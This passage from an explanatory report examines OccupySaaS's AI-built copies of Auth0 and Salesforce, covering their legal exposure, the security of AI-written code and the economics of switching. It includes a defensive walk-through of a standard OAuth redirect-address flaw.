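For OccupySaaS, the copyright risk is in the files around the code. An OpenAPI contract usually includes a sentence or two describing each request, and an agent that has just read Auth0's page may copy Auth0's wording. Across 221 paths, that could add up to a lot of copied text. OccupySaaS's members could leave the descriptions out, as auth0-mock's developers did, or have an agent search their files for long runs of words that also appear on Auth0's site. Repeating an error code such as `invalid_grant` is harmless, because copyright does not protect single words and short phrases.

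### The vendors' terms

A contract can forbid copying that copyright law allows. Salesforce's main customer agreement has long prohibited customers from accessing the service to build a competing product or copy its features, and Okta's customer terms have contained a similar restriction. Cornelißen also mentions terms of use as a possible obstacle to copying a service legally.

A contract binds only those who agree to it. Someone who reads the public documentation without an account has usually agreed to nothing, or at most to a notice at the bottom of a web page. American courts often refuse to enforce such notices if the reader had no reason to be aware of them. Terms accepted with a click are more likely to be enforceable. Okta (2024), for example, treats anyone who ticks a box or submits an integration as having accepted its agreement for the Auth0 Marketplace, where other companies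 offer add-ons. Opening a test account normally involves a similar click.

Whether the members need to accept any terms therefore depends on what they do:

| Activity | Needs an account with the vendor? |
|---|---|
| Reading public API documentation | No |
| Running Auth0's SDKs against ZeroAuthy | No, because the requests never reach Auth0 |
| Running SalesCompel's offline test laboratory | Apparently not |
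| Sending black-box tests to the real Auth0 or Salesforce | Yes |

The method avoids the vendors' terms except in black-box testing, which a volunteer might do with an employer's account. If a programmer at the ticket shop used the shop's Auth0 account to record responses for ZeroAuthy, Okta might suspend the account, and the shop's customers could no longer log in.

To study SAS's software, World Programming bought copies of a cheap edition for learners and clicked to accept a licence that prohibited reverse engineering and limited how buyers could use the program. SAS Institute also sued in the United States, where an appeals court in 2017 upheld a finding that World Programming had broken the licence and obtained the software by fraud. The trial court had tripled the damages to about $79 million. The same conduct was legal in England, because the directive gives the lawful user of a program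 the right to observe, study and test it, and voids any contract term that takes this right away. An English court later refused to enforce the American judgment.

But the European right may not cover the members. The directive gives it to a person entitled to use "a copy" of a program, and a customer of Auth0 never receives one. The Court of Justice does not seem to have decided whether the right extends to software that runs only on the vendor's servers. If it doesn't, a European tester with an Auth0 account has much weaker protection against the contract than World Programming had.

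### Former employees

The members' ban on using a former employer's confidential knowledge matches trade secret law fairly well. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering is a legitimate way to discover one. The EU's directive of the same year also lets people discover secrets by studying a product on the market, unless they have a valid duty not to.

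An ex-employee has a duty not to use a former employer's confidential information, but may take general skills to the next job. A former Okta engineer can use what she knows about designing fast login servers, but not Okta's unpublished rules for recognizing a stolen password, such as how many logins from new countries trigger a warning.

*Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992) shows how a company can recover after copied code gets into its software. A programmer who left Computer Associates for Altai took copies of source code with him and used it for about 30% of a new Altai program, without telling his managers where it came from. When Computer Associates sued, Altai gave eight other programmers a description of what the program had to do, kept the first programmer away from them, and had them rewrite the affected parts. The courts awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for the original version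 and held that the rewritten one did not infringe copyright. The rewrite did not automatically settle the separate trade secrets claim.

If OccupySaaS is mainly one person, it would have trouble doing what Altai did. The members' anonymity also makes the ban on confidential knowledge hard to check. Okta can't compare the contributors with its list of former staff, and companies that want to use ZeroAuthy can't ask where its developers worked before.

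### The names

The members say they use the names of existing products only to describe compatibility. Trademark law in the US and the EU allows this, so the project can say it "works with Auth0's SDKs" if that is true. But their statement doesn't cover the project's own brand names, ZeroAuthy and SalesCompel.

Courts ask whether the public is likely to confuse two brands or think they are connected, and they compare the names' appearance, sound and meaning. "SalesCompel" shares its first half with "Salesforce", and "compel" means much the same as "force". Few CRM buyers would confuse a protest project with a company as large as Salesforce, but American law also protects famous brands against names that weaken them without confusing anyone. Humour is a weak defence when the joke is used as a product's name. The Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case about a dog toy shaped like a whiskey bottle,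 that such names get no special protection as free speech.

The name "ZeroAuthy" swaps the two parts of "Auth0", but it also contains the full name of Authy, an app from the American company Twilio that produces one-time codes for logins. ZeroAuthy handles logins too, including one-time codes, so people could easily mistake it for a Twilio product. The members may have been thinking only of Auth0, but Twilio arguably has a stronger complaint about the name than Auth0 does.

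A trademark dispute would be cheaper to resolve than most of the others, since the members could rename the program without changing how it works.

### Patents

A clean room doesn't protect against patent claims. Someone who has never read another author's code can't have copied it, which is a complete defense to a copyright claim. But a patent covers an invention even if someone else comes up with it independently. An infringer who didn't know about the patent may avoid extra damages but is still liable.

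A company that merely runs a patented method can also be liable, so Okta or Salesforce could sue a business that self-hosts a copy. The Apache License includes a patent licence, but only from the code's contributors, who can't grant rights that belong to Okta.

The patent risk is probably lower for copying standard logins than for copying other features. Companies that contribute to OpenID Connect, a login standard, must promise the OpenID Foundation not to enforce patents that are necessary for implementing it. That promise doesn't cover Auth0's own additions or most of a CRM. Microsoft, which also sells CRM software, sued Salesforce over patents in 2010. Salesforce countersued, and they settled within months.

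The US Supreme Court made software patents easier to challenge in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), when it held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make the idea patentable. The European Patent Convention excludes computer programs "as such", although inventors can patent software that solves a technical problem. But challenging a patent in an American court can cost millions of dollars, and the project's anonymous volunteers, who accept donations, are unlikely to have that much.

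### A test case: chardet

The closest thing to a precedent for an AI rewrite is a dispute among open-source developers that has not reached a court. The dispute is over chardet, a code library that works out which character set a text uses so that programs can display accented letters correctly. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 and released it under the LGPL, a licence that lets anyone use the library but requires modified versions to stay under the same licence. Pilgrim left public life online in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has published every release since 2012.

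Blanchard had long wanted a different licence, partly because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. In 2021 he wrote that he saw no way to change the licence. In early March 2026 he released version 7.0.0, a complete rewrite made with Claude, under the much looser MIT License.

Pilgrim objected the next day. According to *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026), he argued that Blanchard had no right to change the licence because Blanchard knew the original code well, and that a "fancy code generator" gave him no additional rights.

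Blanchard agreed that this had not been a traditional clean room, because he had worked on the old code for more than ten years. But he argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that the new code is not derived from the old, and that he could show this directly. A plagiarism detector found at most 1.29% similarity between version 7.0.0 and the previous release, whereas other releases of chardet were often 80% to 93% similar to each other. He had started Claude in an empty folder without access to the old code, and had told it not to base anything on LGPL-licensed code.

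The separation was not perfect. Willison found in the project's plans that Claude had looked at one file of the old version, a list of character sets and their properties. Claude had also very likely seen all of chardet during training.

*The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) explains why the similarity score doesn't settle whether the new code is a derived work. If someone had an AI translate chardet into a very different programming language, the score would be low, but most people would still consider the result a derived work. Similarly, a Finnish translation of a novel shares almost no words with the original, but the translator still needs permission.

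Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, nevertheless agreed with Blanchard's conclusion. In a comment from late March that Willison quotes, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected material from the old versions in the new one. He added that this was not legal advice and he would probably not have chosen the MIT License himself. Willison also leans towards accepting the rewrite but finds the arguments on both sides credible. The programmer Ronacher (2026) welcomed the rewrite but admitted that he had wanted a different licence for years and was "very biased".

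Fontana's argument is the strongest of these, because Pilgrim would have to show a court what Blanchard had taken. Familiarity with the old code makes copying more plausible, but it isn't copying. OccupySaaS is in a better position than Blanchard on most points:

| | chardet 7.0.0 | ZeroAuthy |
|---|---|---|
| Had the developer seen the original code? | Yes, for more than ten years | No, according to the members |
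| Had the AI model? | Very likely | Probably not, since Okta keeps the server code private |
| Did the agent look at it during the work? | Yes, one file | It couldn't, unless somebody supplied leaked code |
| Name of the new program | The same as the old | Different |
| Who can compare the two programs? | Anyone | Only Okta |

The library's name mattered more to the people arguing than it does in copyright law. Corbet suspects that the reaction would have been much milder if Blanchard had published the same code as a new library called "detectchar".

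In other respects, chardet is a poor guide. Pilgrim is one person, and Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be very expensive and might not work. Okta and Salesforce, by contrast, have lawyers on staff. Willison expects "well-funded litigation" once companies see their own products under threat.

### What if the code resembles the training data?

If an agent reproduced a passage from another open-source login server, the members could be infringing that project's copyright. Emanuilov and Margoni warn that language models can, in extreme cases, repeat source code word for word. When Guadamuz asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its abilities, it answered in part that it could not always tell whether its code resembled something from its training. A model's description of itself is weak evidence, but the members can't look inside the model to check.

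Copying by accident would be no excuse. In 1976, an American court held the former Beatle George Harrison liable for "My Sweet Lord" because he had unconsciously reproduced the tune of an older song. If an agent reproduces 200 lines of code from somebody else's login server, a judge might treat it the same way and hold the person who published them responsible.

The consequences of copying code depend on the original's licence. If the lines came from Ory Hydra, which also uses the Apache License, the members could fix the problem by adding a notice. Zitadel, another login server written in Go, moved to the stricter AGPL in 2025. If the members had copied a substantial passage from Zitadel's AGPL code, they could not offer it under the Apache License, so they would have to remove it or change their own licence.

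Courts have said little about this so far. Anonymous programmers sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of public code from GitHub, and an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the judges ruled the programmers had not given enough notice of their argument about the code that goes into an AI. Because that ruling was procedural, it gives little guidance on the legality of what an AI produces.

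European cases have involved other kinds of text. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that reproducing them in answers infringed copyright. It held OpenAI responsible, not the users, whose prompts had been simple. Inside IT's *KI-Chatbots können Urheberrecht verletzen* (2026) reported on 3 November that a non-binding opinion submitted to the EU's Court of Justice concludes that chatbots can infringe copyright when they retrieve press articles to answer a question. Copying is harder to judge in programs than in lyrics, because two programmers who follow the same standard will often write similar lines independently.

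### Who owns code that an AI wrote?

If nobody holds a copyright in ZeroAuthy's code, the members have nothing to license, and anyone can use the code without following the Apache License's conditions.

The US Copyright Office said in a January 2025 report that copyright requires a human author and that, with the technology of that time, prompts alone did not give a person enough control over the result to count as its author. A person can still own text they wrote that remains visible in the result, as well as their creative changes to the AI's output or creative arrangement of it. The Office decides case by case.

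Courts have confirmed the need for a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court refused copyright for a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. The case did not involve a person claiming to be the author of a work made with AI's help. In *AI has no copyright?*, Guadamuz (2026) calls the popular belief that AI works never have copyright an "article of faith". He notes that the best-known examples are all American, and that by one estimate AI now writes about half of all new code. If all of that code lacked copyright, a very large industry would unknowingly be making products that others could freely copy.

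Under the Copyright Office's approach, ZeroAuthy would probably have partial copyright protection. A person may own a specification they wrote, the overall design, and passages they rewrote during review. Long stretches of code that an agent wrote and a reviewer merely accepted would probably belong to nobody. Anthropic's terms don't change this, because they give users only the rights Anthropic has in Claude's output, and Anthropic may have none.

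In the EU, copyright protects a program if it is its author's own intellectual creation, and the Court of Justice has not yet applied that test to code written by AI. A German case raised a related question about a song. A woman said she had written the lyrics herself, and her partner then used the AI music generator Suno to produce the recording. Another artist released songs containing much of the text and argued that the lyrics were free to use because an AI had written them. *Songtext geschützt trotz KI* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the appeals court in Frankfurt protected the lyrics. So using AI for one part of a work doesn't take away a person's rights in another part. The woman had also recorded a first draft of her text, and developers who want to claim their share of a program will need similar records.

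Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses are already documenting what their engineers contribute and relying more on trade secrets. OccupySaaS can document its engineers' contributions too, but it can't protect its code as a trade secret because it publishes all of it.

The members would lose less than most software owners if their code turned out not to be protected by copyright, because their licence already allows nearly everything. One reader of Corbet's article likewise considers the MIT License close to having no copyright at all. He thinks copyright really matters for licences like the GPL, which require people who publish changed versions to share their source code. The practical difference for OccupySaaS would be that Okta could put ZeroAuthy's code into a paid product without crediting the project.

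### What the vendors could do

If a vendor such as Okta believed a copy contained its code or text, it could ask GitHub to take the material down under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, without first filing a lawsuit. GitHub normally complies, because doing so protects it from liability. The members could have the material restored by sending a counter-notice. The law requires a counter-notice to include a name, address and telephone number, so at least one of the anonymous members would have to reveal their identity to the vendor. That member would also have to consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court.

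This procedure covers only copyright, so Okta could not properly use it for patent or breach-of-contract claims. For those claims, Okta could sue unnamed defendants and ask the court to order GitHub, Discord or the donation services to disclose what they know about the account holders.

Taking the code off GitHub would not remove it from the servers of companies that had already downloaded it. If the code infringed a copyright or patent, those companies could be liable themselves, even if they had trusted the members' assurances. Commercial vendors usually promise to defend their customers against such claims, but the Apache License doesn't include that promise. A company that wanted compensation from the members would first have to find out who they are.

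## Would it be safe to run one of these copies?

ZeroAuthy isn't yet safe to use for real customers or staff, and its makers advise against it. No outside expert seems to have published a security review of it, and researchers have found serious security flaws in other AI-written programs that worked well. A company that used it would also depend on one anonymous account for fixes. The risk is small if a programmer runs it on a laptop with invented users.

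SalesCompel can do so little that few companies would move their records to it anyway, so for now the question matters mostly for ZeroAuthy.

### Why a login server is a severe test

A security flaw in a login server can do more damage than one in most other programs, because it can expose every application that relies on the server to identify users. The ticket shop might use one server for its website, the concert halls' sales portal and its staff's refund tool. An attacker who stole the server's private signing key could forge tokens for any customer or employee, and all three applications would accept them.

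Such holes are hard to notice because ordinary logins keep working. *OAuth's rough month* (2026), a blog post from WorkOS, which sells login services, describes five recent ones. One was in n8n, a tool for automating office work that lets partner companies vouch for their own users. n8n checked that a trusted partner had signed a token, but not that the partner was entitled to vouch for that user, so one partner's customer could get into the account of another partner's customer if their identifiers matched. RabbitMQ, which passes messages between programs, had an obsolete address that gave anyone who could reach it a secret password for login servers such as Auth0. The hole had reportedly been there for more than two years.

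### How an attacker could take over an account

When a customer logs in to the ticket shop, the shop's program tells the login server where to send the one-time code. Suppose the shop has registered the address `https://tickets.example/callback`, but the server never checks that the address in the request is the same. An attacker could use this as follows:

1. The attacker writes a login request in the shop's name, with `https://attacker.example` as the return address. The request needs the shop's client ID, which isn't secret, because the shop's website sends it to every visitor's browser.
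2. The attacker emails the request to a customer as a link, perhaps with the news that her concert has moved. The link leads to the shop's real login server, so it looks genuine.
3. She logs in. If she is already logged in, the server may not ask her for anything.
4. The server issues a code and sends her browser to the attacker's site with it.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for tokens and can now see her tickets and order history.

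PKCE stops a thief who doesn't have the verifier, but here the attacker started the login, chose the verifier and put the matching challenge into the link.

The server can prevent this by checking, before step 3, that the requested address is one the shop has registered. If it isn't, the server shows an error and doesn't redirect the browser. The IETF maintains OAuth 2.0, and its *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* requires the requested address to match a registered one exactly, except that port numbers may differ when an app runs on the user's own device.

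Servers that accept patterns instead of exact addresses have had trouble checking addresses correctly. The IETF gives the example of `https://*.somesite.example/*`, which should cover every subdomain of one site. A careless server may let the star stand for any characters and accept `https://attacker.example/.somesite.example`, which belongs to someone else. This is a problem for a drop-in replacement because Auth0 lets its customers register patterns for subdomains. ZeroAuthy's builders must either refuse these patterns, so that some customers' settings won't carry over, or write the riskier kind of check.

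A test with Auth0's SDK wouldn't reveal a missing address check, since the SDK always sends the shop's real address. The OpenID Foundation's tests include a login with an unregistered address, so ZeroAuthy presumably refused that login when it was certified in October.

### Cloudflare's library

Cloudflare, an American internet company, made the same mistake in a library it had written largely with Claude, which lets programmers add the server's side of OAuth to their own applications. Kenton Varda, the engineer who led the work in early 2025, had expected to laugh at the AI's code and was surprised by how good it was. He estimated that the library took a few days with AI and would have taken weeks or months by hand (quoted in Willison, 2025). He called it a nearly ideal job for AI because the standard was well known and the API was clearly specified. Both are also true of much of ZeroAuthy.

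According to Cloudflare, security experts familiar with the OAuth standards checked every line against them. The company also published the prompts, which show what a knowledgeable reviewer can catch. Claude once encrypted some user data with a key derived from a hash of the user's token. The library stored the same hash next to the encrypted data, so anyone who stole the database could have decrypted that data. Varda noticed and had Claude derive the key differently. A commenter in *A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library* (itsadok, 2025), a Hacker News discussion, concluded that AI makes people properly efficient only if they can competently review its work.

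The reviewers still missed the return address. OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider missing validation of redirect_uri on authorize endpoint* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, explains that the library checked the address only when an application exchanged the code for tokens. By then an attacker may already have the code. If the server only checks then that the address is on the shop's list, the attacker can pass by giving the shop's real address. The attack worked only if the victim had approved the application before and the server automatically approved returning users, which OSV notes many servers do.

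According to the same entry, the library's author "knew what he was doing but flubbed it": he had thought about the check a lot while designing the library, then forgot to make sure it was in the code.

A second flaw appeared in the database on the same day, 1 May 2025. OSV's *@cloudflare/workers-oauth-provider PKCE bypass via downgrade attack* (2025) reports that an attacker could make the library skip the PKCE check. In a typical downgrade attack, the attacker removes the challenge from the first message, so the server has nothing to compare the verifier with and lets the request through. The IETF's rules require servers to reject a verifier if the login began without a challenge.

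Cloudflare fixed both flaws in version 0.0.5. By mid-2026, stack.watch's *CloudFlare Workers Oauth Provider*, a page that collects reports of such flaws, listed no new ones for that year. The page rates the PKCE flaw 9.8 out of 10, while OSV rates it 5.3, so a company can't rely on the score alone to decide how urgently to update.

People make this mistake without AI too, which is why the IETF devoted several pages to return addresses. But the case is discouraging for ZeroAuthy because Cloudflare was in a better position to review its code. Cloudflare's whole package is 93 kilobytes, or about 2,300 lines at 40 characters a line. OccupySaaS's two programs had more than 150,000 lines after three weeks, and apparently one person to read most of them.

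### How often does AI write insecure code?

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, collected 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and had AI agents write it again from descriptions that said what the code should do but never mentioned security. They did this at three sizes: a function, whole files, and a larger part of the program, up to about 8,000 lines. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and replayed an attack on it.

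The six models produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1% of tasks. No model did this at all three sizes for more than 12% of the vulnerabilities. The agents did worst where security depended on an unstated rule, and working longer didn't help.

Every task behind these numbers concerns a place where the original developers had already made a dangerous mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities that had needed large repairs in large programs. The numbers therefore don't show that three quarters of all AI-written code is insecure.

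Other results vary with the method. The table draws on two studies of AI-written code, *Broken by Default* (2026) and *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), and two research reviews, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

| Test | Result | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| 105 tasks in the languages C and C++, based on old vulnerabilities in 41 open-source projects | The best agent's code was correct and secure in 23.8% | *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* |
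| Web-server programs, attacked with real exploits | Attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked | *Beyond Passing Tests* |
| 500 requests to each of seven older or smaller models | 48.4% to 62.4% of the answers were vulnerable | *Broken by Default* |
| 7,703 files on GitHub that name an AI tool as author | 12.1% of the files had a detectable weakness | *Securing AI-Generated Code* |

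The GitHub figure is much lower, partly because it covers everyday code of every kind and counts only the weaknesses that a scanner can detect. The other tests concentrate on code where mistakes are dangerous. A login server contains a lot of such code, so the higher figures are probably the better guide to ZeroAuthy. ZeroAuthy does have the advantage of being written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors that make C programs vulnerable, but Go doesn't prevent mistakes such as failing to check the address users are sent back to after they log in.

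How AI-written code compares with people's is less clear. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a study that put an early AI assistant in situations where human developers had introduced a vulnerability. The assistant repeated the mistake more often than it wrote the corrected version, but not every time. In another study, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

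Agents do better when somebody tells them what to protect. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write 28 web-server programs with and without a list of security requirements:

| | Without the requirements | With the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that worked | 26 | 21 |
| Of these, programs that resisted every attack | 17 (65%) | 18 (86%) |

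The share of secure programs rose, but the number that were both secure and working went up by only one. Some programs failed because they were stricter than the benchmark allowed for. One required a password of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`. The sample is small, and Farinha was testing requirements from his own manual.

The members of OccupySaaS can give their agents the IETF's rules in the same way. But they can't make the copy as strict as possible, because a drop-in replacement has to accept what the original accepts. If ZeroAuthy refused short passwords that Auth0 had allowed, some of the ticket shop's customers couldn't log in after the switch.

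### AI can also find the holes

AI is also becoming good at finding such flaws. According to WorkOS, an AI agent called Strix reported the flaw in n8n after selecting that part of the software for closer inspection. n8n's developers released a fix on 24 June 2026, two weeks before the flaw became public.

The American defence research agency DARPA tested this on a larger scale in a competition that ended in August 2025. The finalists' AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source programs and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

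OccupySaaS's members could run an agent of this kind after every change. But attackers can also run one on ZeroAuthy's public code, and they need to find only one hole that the members missed.

### Who would look after it?

Cornelißen's doubts about ZeroAuthy are mostly about what happens after installation. The work doesn't disappear when a company stops paying Okta:

| Job | With Auth0 | With a self-hosted ZeroAuthy |
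|---|---|---|
| Repairing a hole | Okta repairs its own servers | A volunteer publishes a repair, and the company installs it |
| Answering at night | Okta's staff, to the extent that the customer's plan includes it | The company's own staff |
| Paying for a security audit | Okta, from subscriptions | Nobody so far |
| Noticing a break-in | Okta and the customer | The company |

The first job is the most urgent because attackers can learn where the hole was from a published fix, and every server remains vulnerable until its owner installs the new version. The ticket shop would need somebody who follows the project's announcements and can update the server on a Saturday. If the server fails an hour before a popular band's tickets go on sale, nobody can log in to buy them, and no contract obliges anyone on the project to help.

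A professional audit of a login server typically costs tens of thousands of dollars. The members rely on donations and haven't announced an audit. A large company that wanted to use ZeroAuthy could pay for one and publish the result, which would help other users too. But the code changes so fast that the audit would soon be out of date.

The main contributor might also find a new job and stop. The Apache License would let anyone carry on from the existing code, and users wouldn't lose the program they had installed, but somebody would have to understand the code well enough to repair it. Agents can help by reading and explaining it, and the specification and tests would help too. For a small company, moving to another login server might still be cheaper than taking over this one.

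Taking on a new maintainer can be dangerous. XZ Utils, a free compression program found on most Linux systems, depended for years on one overworked volunteer. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes for about two years, gained the right to publish releases, and in early 2024 added a back door that could have let an attacker into many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because his logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. ZeroAuthy's users can't check who its maintainers are either, and anyone who took over the main account could send them a harmful update.

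### What AI-written contributions do to maintainers

More helpers would reduce the dependence on one person. On its home page, the project tells volunteers, "You need a laptop and an afternoon." But a volunteer with an AI agent can produce thousands of lines of code in an afternoon, and a maintainer will need longer than that to read them properly.

Other open-source projects have already had this problem. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, complained in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports it received were worthless AI text. Only about one in 20 reports that year had described a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026. But AI has also helped curl. In autumn 2025, a researcher who used better AI tools and knew how to judge their results sent Stenberg a long list of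 possible faults, which led to about 50 corrections.

Much less is known about how AI-written code holds up after a project accepts it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that earlier research mostly examined new code. The study instead follows contributions by agents and people to the same projects after acceptance. For a login server that has to last for years, that evidence would be more useful than another count of mistakes in first drafts. *Securing AI-Generated Code* also cites research on automation bias, which found that developers trust AI-written code too much and skip critical review. Tired volunteers with a long queue of code to check would be especially likely to skip it.

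### Paid services get broken into too

Okta's customers have had security problems too. In September and October 2023, an attacker used a stolen login to get into Okta's customer support system and read files belonging to 134 customers. Some were recordings of browser sessions that customers had uploaded to help Okta's staff find a fault. The recordings included tokens that kept administrators logged in, and the attacker used these to take over sessions at five customers. BeyondTrust, a security company and Okta customer, had warned Okta on 2 October, about two weeks before Okta shut the attacker out. In late November, Okta added that the attacker had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. Okta said Auth0's separate support system was not affected.

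Thieves also stole data from many Salesforce customers in 2025. In one series of attacks, callers posing as IT support talked employees into connecting a data-export program that the thieves controlled. In August, thieves used tokens stolen from Drift, a chat tool that companies connect to Salesforce, to reach the records of more than 700 organizations. Salesforce said neither series of attacks involved a flaw in its platform.

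A self-hosted copy would have protected a company from the attack on Okta's support system, because Okta would have held none of its files. It wouldn't necessarily have helped against the thefts from Salesforce's customers. If the coffee-machine supplier had given a chat tool full access to SalesCompel, a thief with the tool's token could have copied the same contacts. An employee who is fooled by a caller pretending to be from IT would probably be fooled whatever software the company uses.

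A big vendor is a more attractive target because one break-in can reach hundreds of customers. But it has specialists who look for intruders, and the ticket shop probably has none.

Customers can check open code instead of trusting its maker. The ticket shop can hire someone to check how ZeroAuthy compares return addresses, whereas Auth0's customers can't read its server code and have to trust Okta and its auditors. But open code is only safer if someone checks it. RabbitMQ's code is public too, and the address that gave away secrets still went unreported for years.

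### Uses that carry little risk

ZeroAuthy is safest when used as Cornelißen recommends, as a local stand-in for Auth0 in automated tests with invented users. The server should accept connections only from the computer that runs the tests. It also shouldn't have access to the passwords and keys that programmers often keep on such machines for publishing their own software, in case a future version of ZeroAuthy contains harmful code. For the same reason, the shop should choose one version and update it deliberately instead of downloading the latest one for every test.

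The worst mistake would be to leave the test server's address in the live website's settings. The website would then accept tokens signed with the test server's key, and test keys are often stored where many people can read them. Anyone who had the key could log in as any customer. An automatic check that blocks any release whose settings contain that address would prevent this.

ZeroAuthy is also suitable for practising attacks. Attacking the real Auth0 requires Okta's permission, but anyone may attack a copy on their own computer. The IETF's rules suggest some requests that a sound server has to refuse:

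| Request | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A login with a return address that the application never registered | An error page, and no code |
| A code with the wrong verifier | `invalid_grant` |
| A code with a verifier, although the login began without a challenge | A refusal |
| A code that an application has already used | A refusal, and preferably the cancellation of the tokens issued for it |
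| A login with an unencrypted return address (`http://`) on another computer | A refusal |

A programmer could have an agent write these tests in an afternoon and report any failures to the project. That would be more useful than adding features, and it wouldn't put any real account at risk.

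## Could free copies draw customers away from paid services?

Free copies will probably take few customers from Auth0 or Salesforce in the next year or two. Companies could already get free login servers and free CRMs ten years ago, and many chose to pay. A working copy could still lower prices for customers who stay. Cheap copying threatens small software firms more than it threatens Auth0 or Salesforce.

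### Free alternatives came first

Red Hat released Keycloak in 2014, and the free CRM EspoCRM dates from about the same time. A software directory's page, *20 self-hosted Auth0 alternatives*, suggests how many rivals ZeroAuthy has. Keycloak has the same Apache License as ZeroAuthy and supports SAML, which ZeroAuthy doesn't. About 37,500 people have starred Keycloak on GitHub, which is similar to bookmarking it.

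The paid services grew anyway. Okta paid about $6.5 billion for Auth0 in 2021, when Keycloak was seven years old. Okta (2024) reported revenue of $665 million for the quarter that ended in October 2024. Two years later, quarterly revenue was $834 million, 25% more, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Okta Stock Beat, Topped $5 Billion in Backlog, and Still Dropped 8%*. Both figures include Okta's other products. Salesforce's yearly revenue was about $4 billion when EspoCRM appeared. The company now expects more than $46 billion for the current year, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026), though it has bought many companies since EspoCRM appeared.

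This growth doesn't prove that free programs had no effect, since Okta might have charged more if Keycloak hadn't existed. But a free licence was clearly not enough to make customers abandon paid services. The likely reason, according to *Open source CIAM alternatives*, a guide to free software for customer logins, is that the main cost is installing, scaling and patching the server and being on call for it. The guide describes the main benefit of self-hosting as control over where the data is and when to upgrade.

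### What compatibility adds

ZeroAuthy is meant to be a drop-in replacement for Auth0, unlike Keycloak. To move to Keycloak, the ticket shop would have to replace Auth0's SDK in its website and its app, rewrite every program that uses the Management API, and test all of it again.

Compatibility also makes the move easier to undo. If ZeroAuthy failed in its first week, the shop could change the address back and lose only the accounts and passwords customers had created or changed since the switch. A company that has rewritten its programs for Keycloak would find it much harder to go back.

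But customers pay for several things that an API doesn't contain. Before signing a contract, a large concert hall may ask the ticket shop for an auditor's report on how the shop protects data. Auth0 has such reports for its servers, but if the shop ran ZeroAuthy, it would have to pay an auditor to examine its own server.

Auth0 tells start-ups that they can "pass vendor security reviews with ease". It also offers them a place in Okta's catalogue of ready-made connections, where it says more than 17,000 large buyers can find them. A start-up that sells software to banks might consider the subscription worthwhile for that listing alone, and ZeroAuthy could not offer the same listing just by adding code.

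### What would switching cost a company with 200 employees?

Suppose a smaller coffee-machine supplier has 200 employees, and 100 of them use Salesforce. The supplier pays $210,000 a year at the list price of $2,100 per seat. Suppose also that SalesCompel could do everything the supplier needs, which it can't yet.

The numbers below are round guesses, except for the list price. The table leaves out the work of managing users and tidying up records because both options require it.

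| Cost of the free copy | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and backups | $1,000 a month | $12,000 |
| Staff time | Half the time of an engineer who costs the company $180,000 a year | $90,000 |
| Security | One outside test a year | $25,000 |
| Migration | $240,000 to move the data, rebuild the automations and retrain staff, spread over three years | $80,000 |
| Risk | A 5% chance each year of a failure that Salesforce would have avoided, costing $400,000 | $20,000 |
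| **Total** | | **$227,000** |

The free copy would cost $17,000 a year more than the subscription. But its costs hardly change with the number of users, whereas the subscription rises by $2,100 with each one. To find where the two are equal:

**break-even number of seats = yearly cost of the copy ÷ yearly price of a seat**

Dividing $227,000 by $2,100 gives 108.1, so the copy becomes cheaper at 109 seats. If all 200 employees needed a seat, the subscription would cost $420,000 a year, and the supplier would save $193,000 a year by switching.

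Changing one assumption at a time moves that point a long way:

| Change | Yearly cost of the copy | Copy is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| None | $227,000 | 109 seats |
| AI agents halve the engineer's share of the work | $182,000 | 87 seats |
| The supplier keeps the copy for six years instead of three | $187,000 | 90 seats |
| The copy has a different API, and rewriting the supplier's other programs adds $60,000 to the migration | $247,000 | 118 seats |
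| Salesforce gives a 25% discount | $227,000 | 145 seats |
| The chance of a serious failure is 25% a year | $307,000 | 147 seats |

If these guesses are right, compatibility saves the supplier $20,000 a year, and Salesforce could match that saving with a 10% discount. Compatibility would be worth more to a company with dozens of connected programs and few automations.

The ticket shop's migration would be much cheaper. But even if the migration were free, the servers, staff time, security test and risk in the first table would come to $147,000 a year. ZeroAuthy would save the shop money only if it was paying Auth0 more than that, and many Auth0 customers pay far less. The risk is also higher for a login server, because a failure stops all sales.

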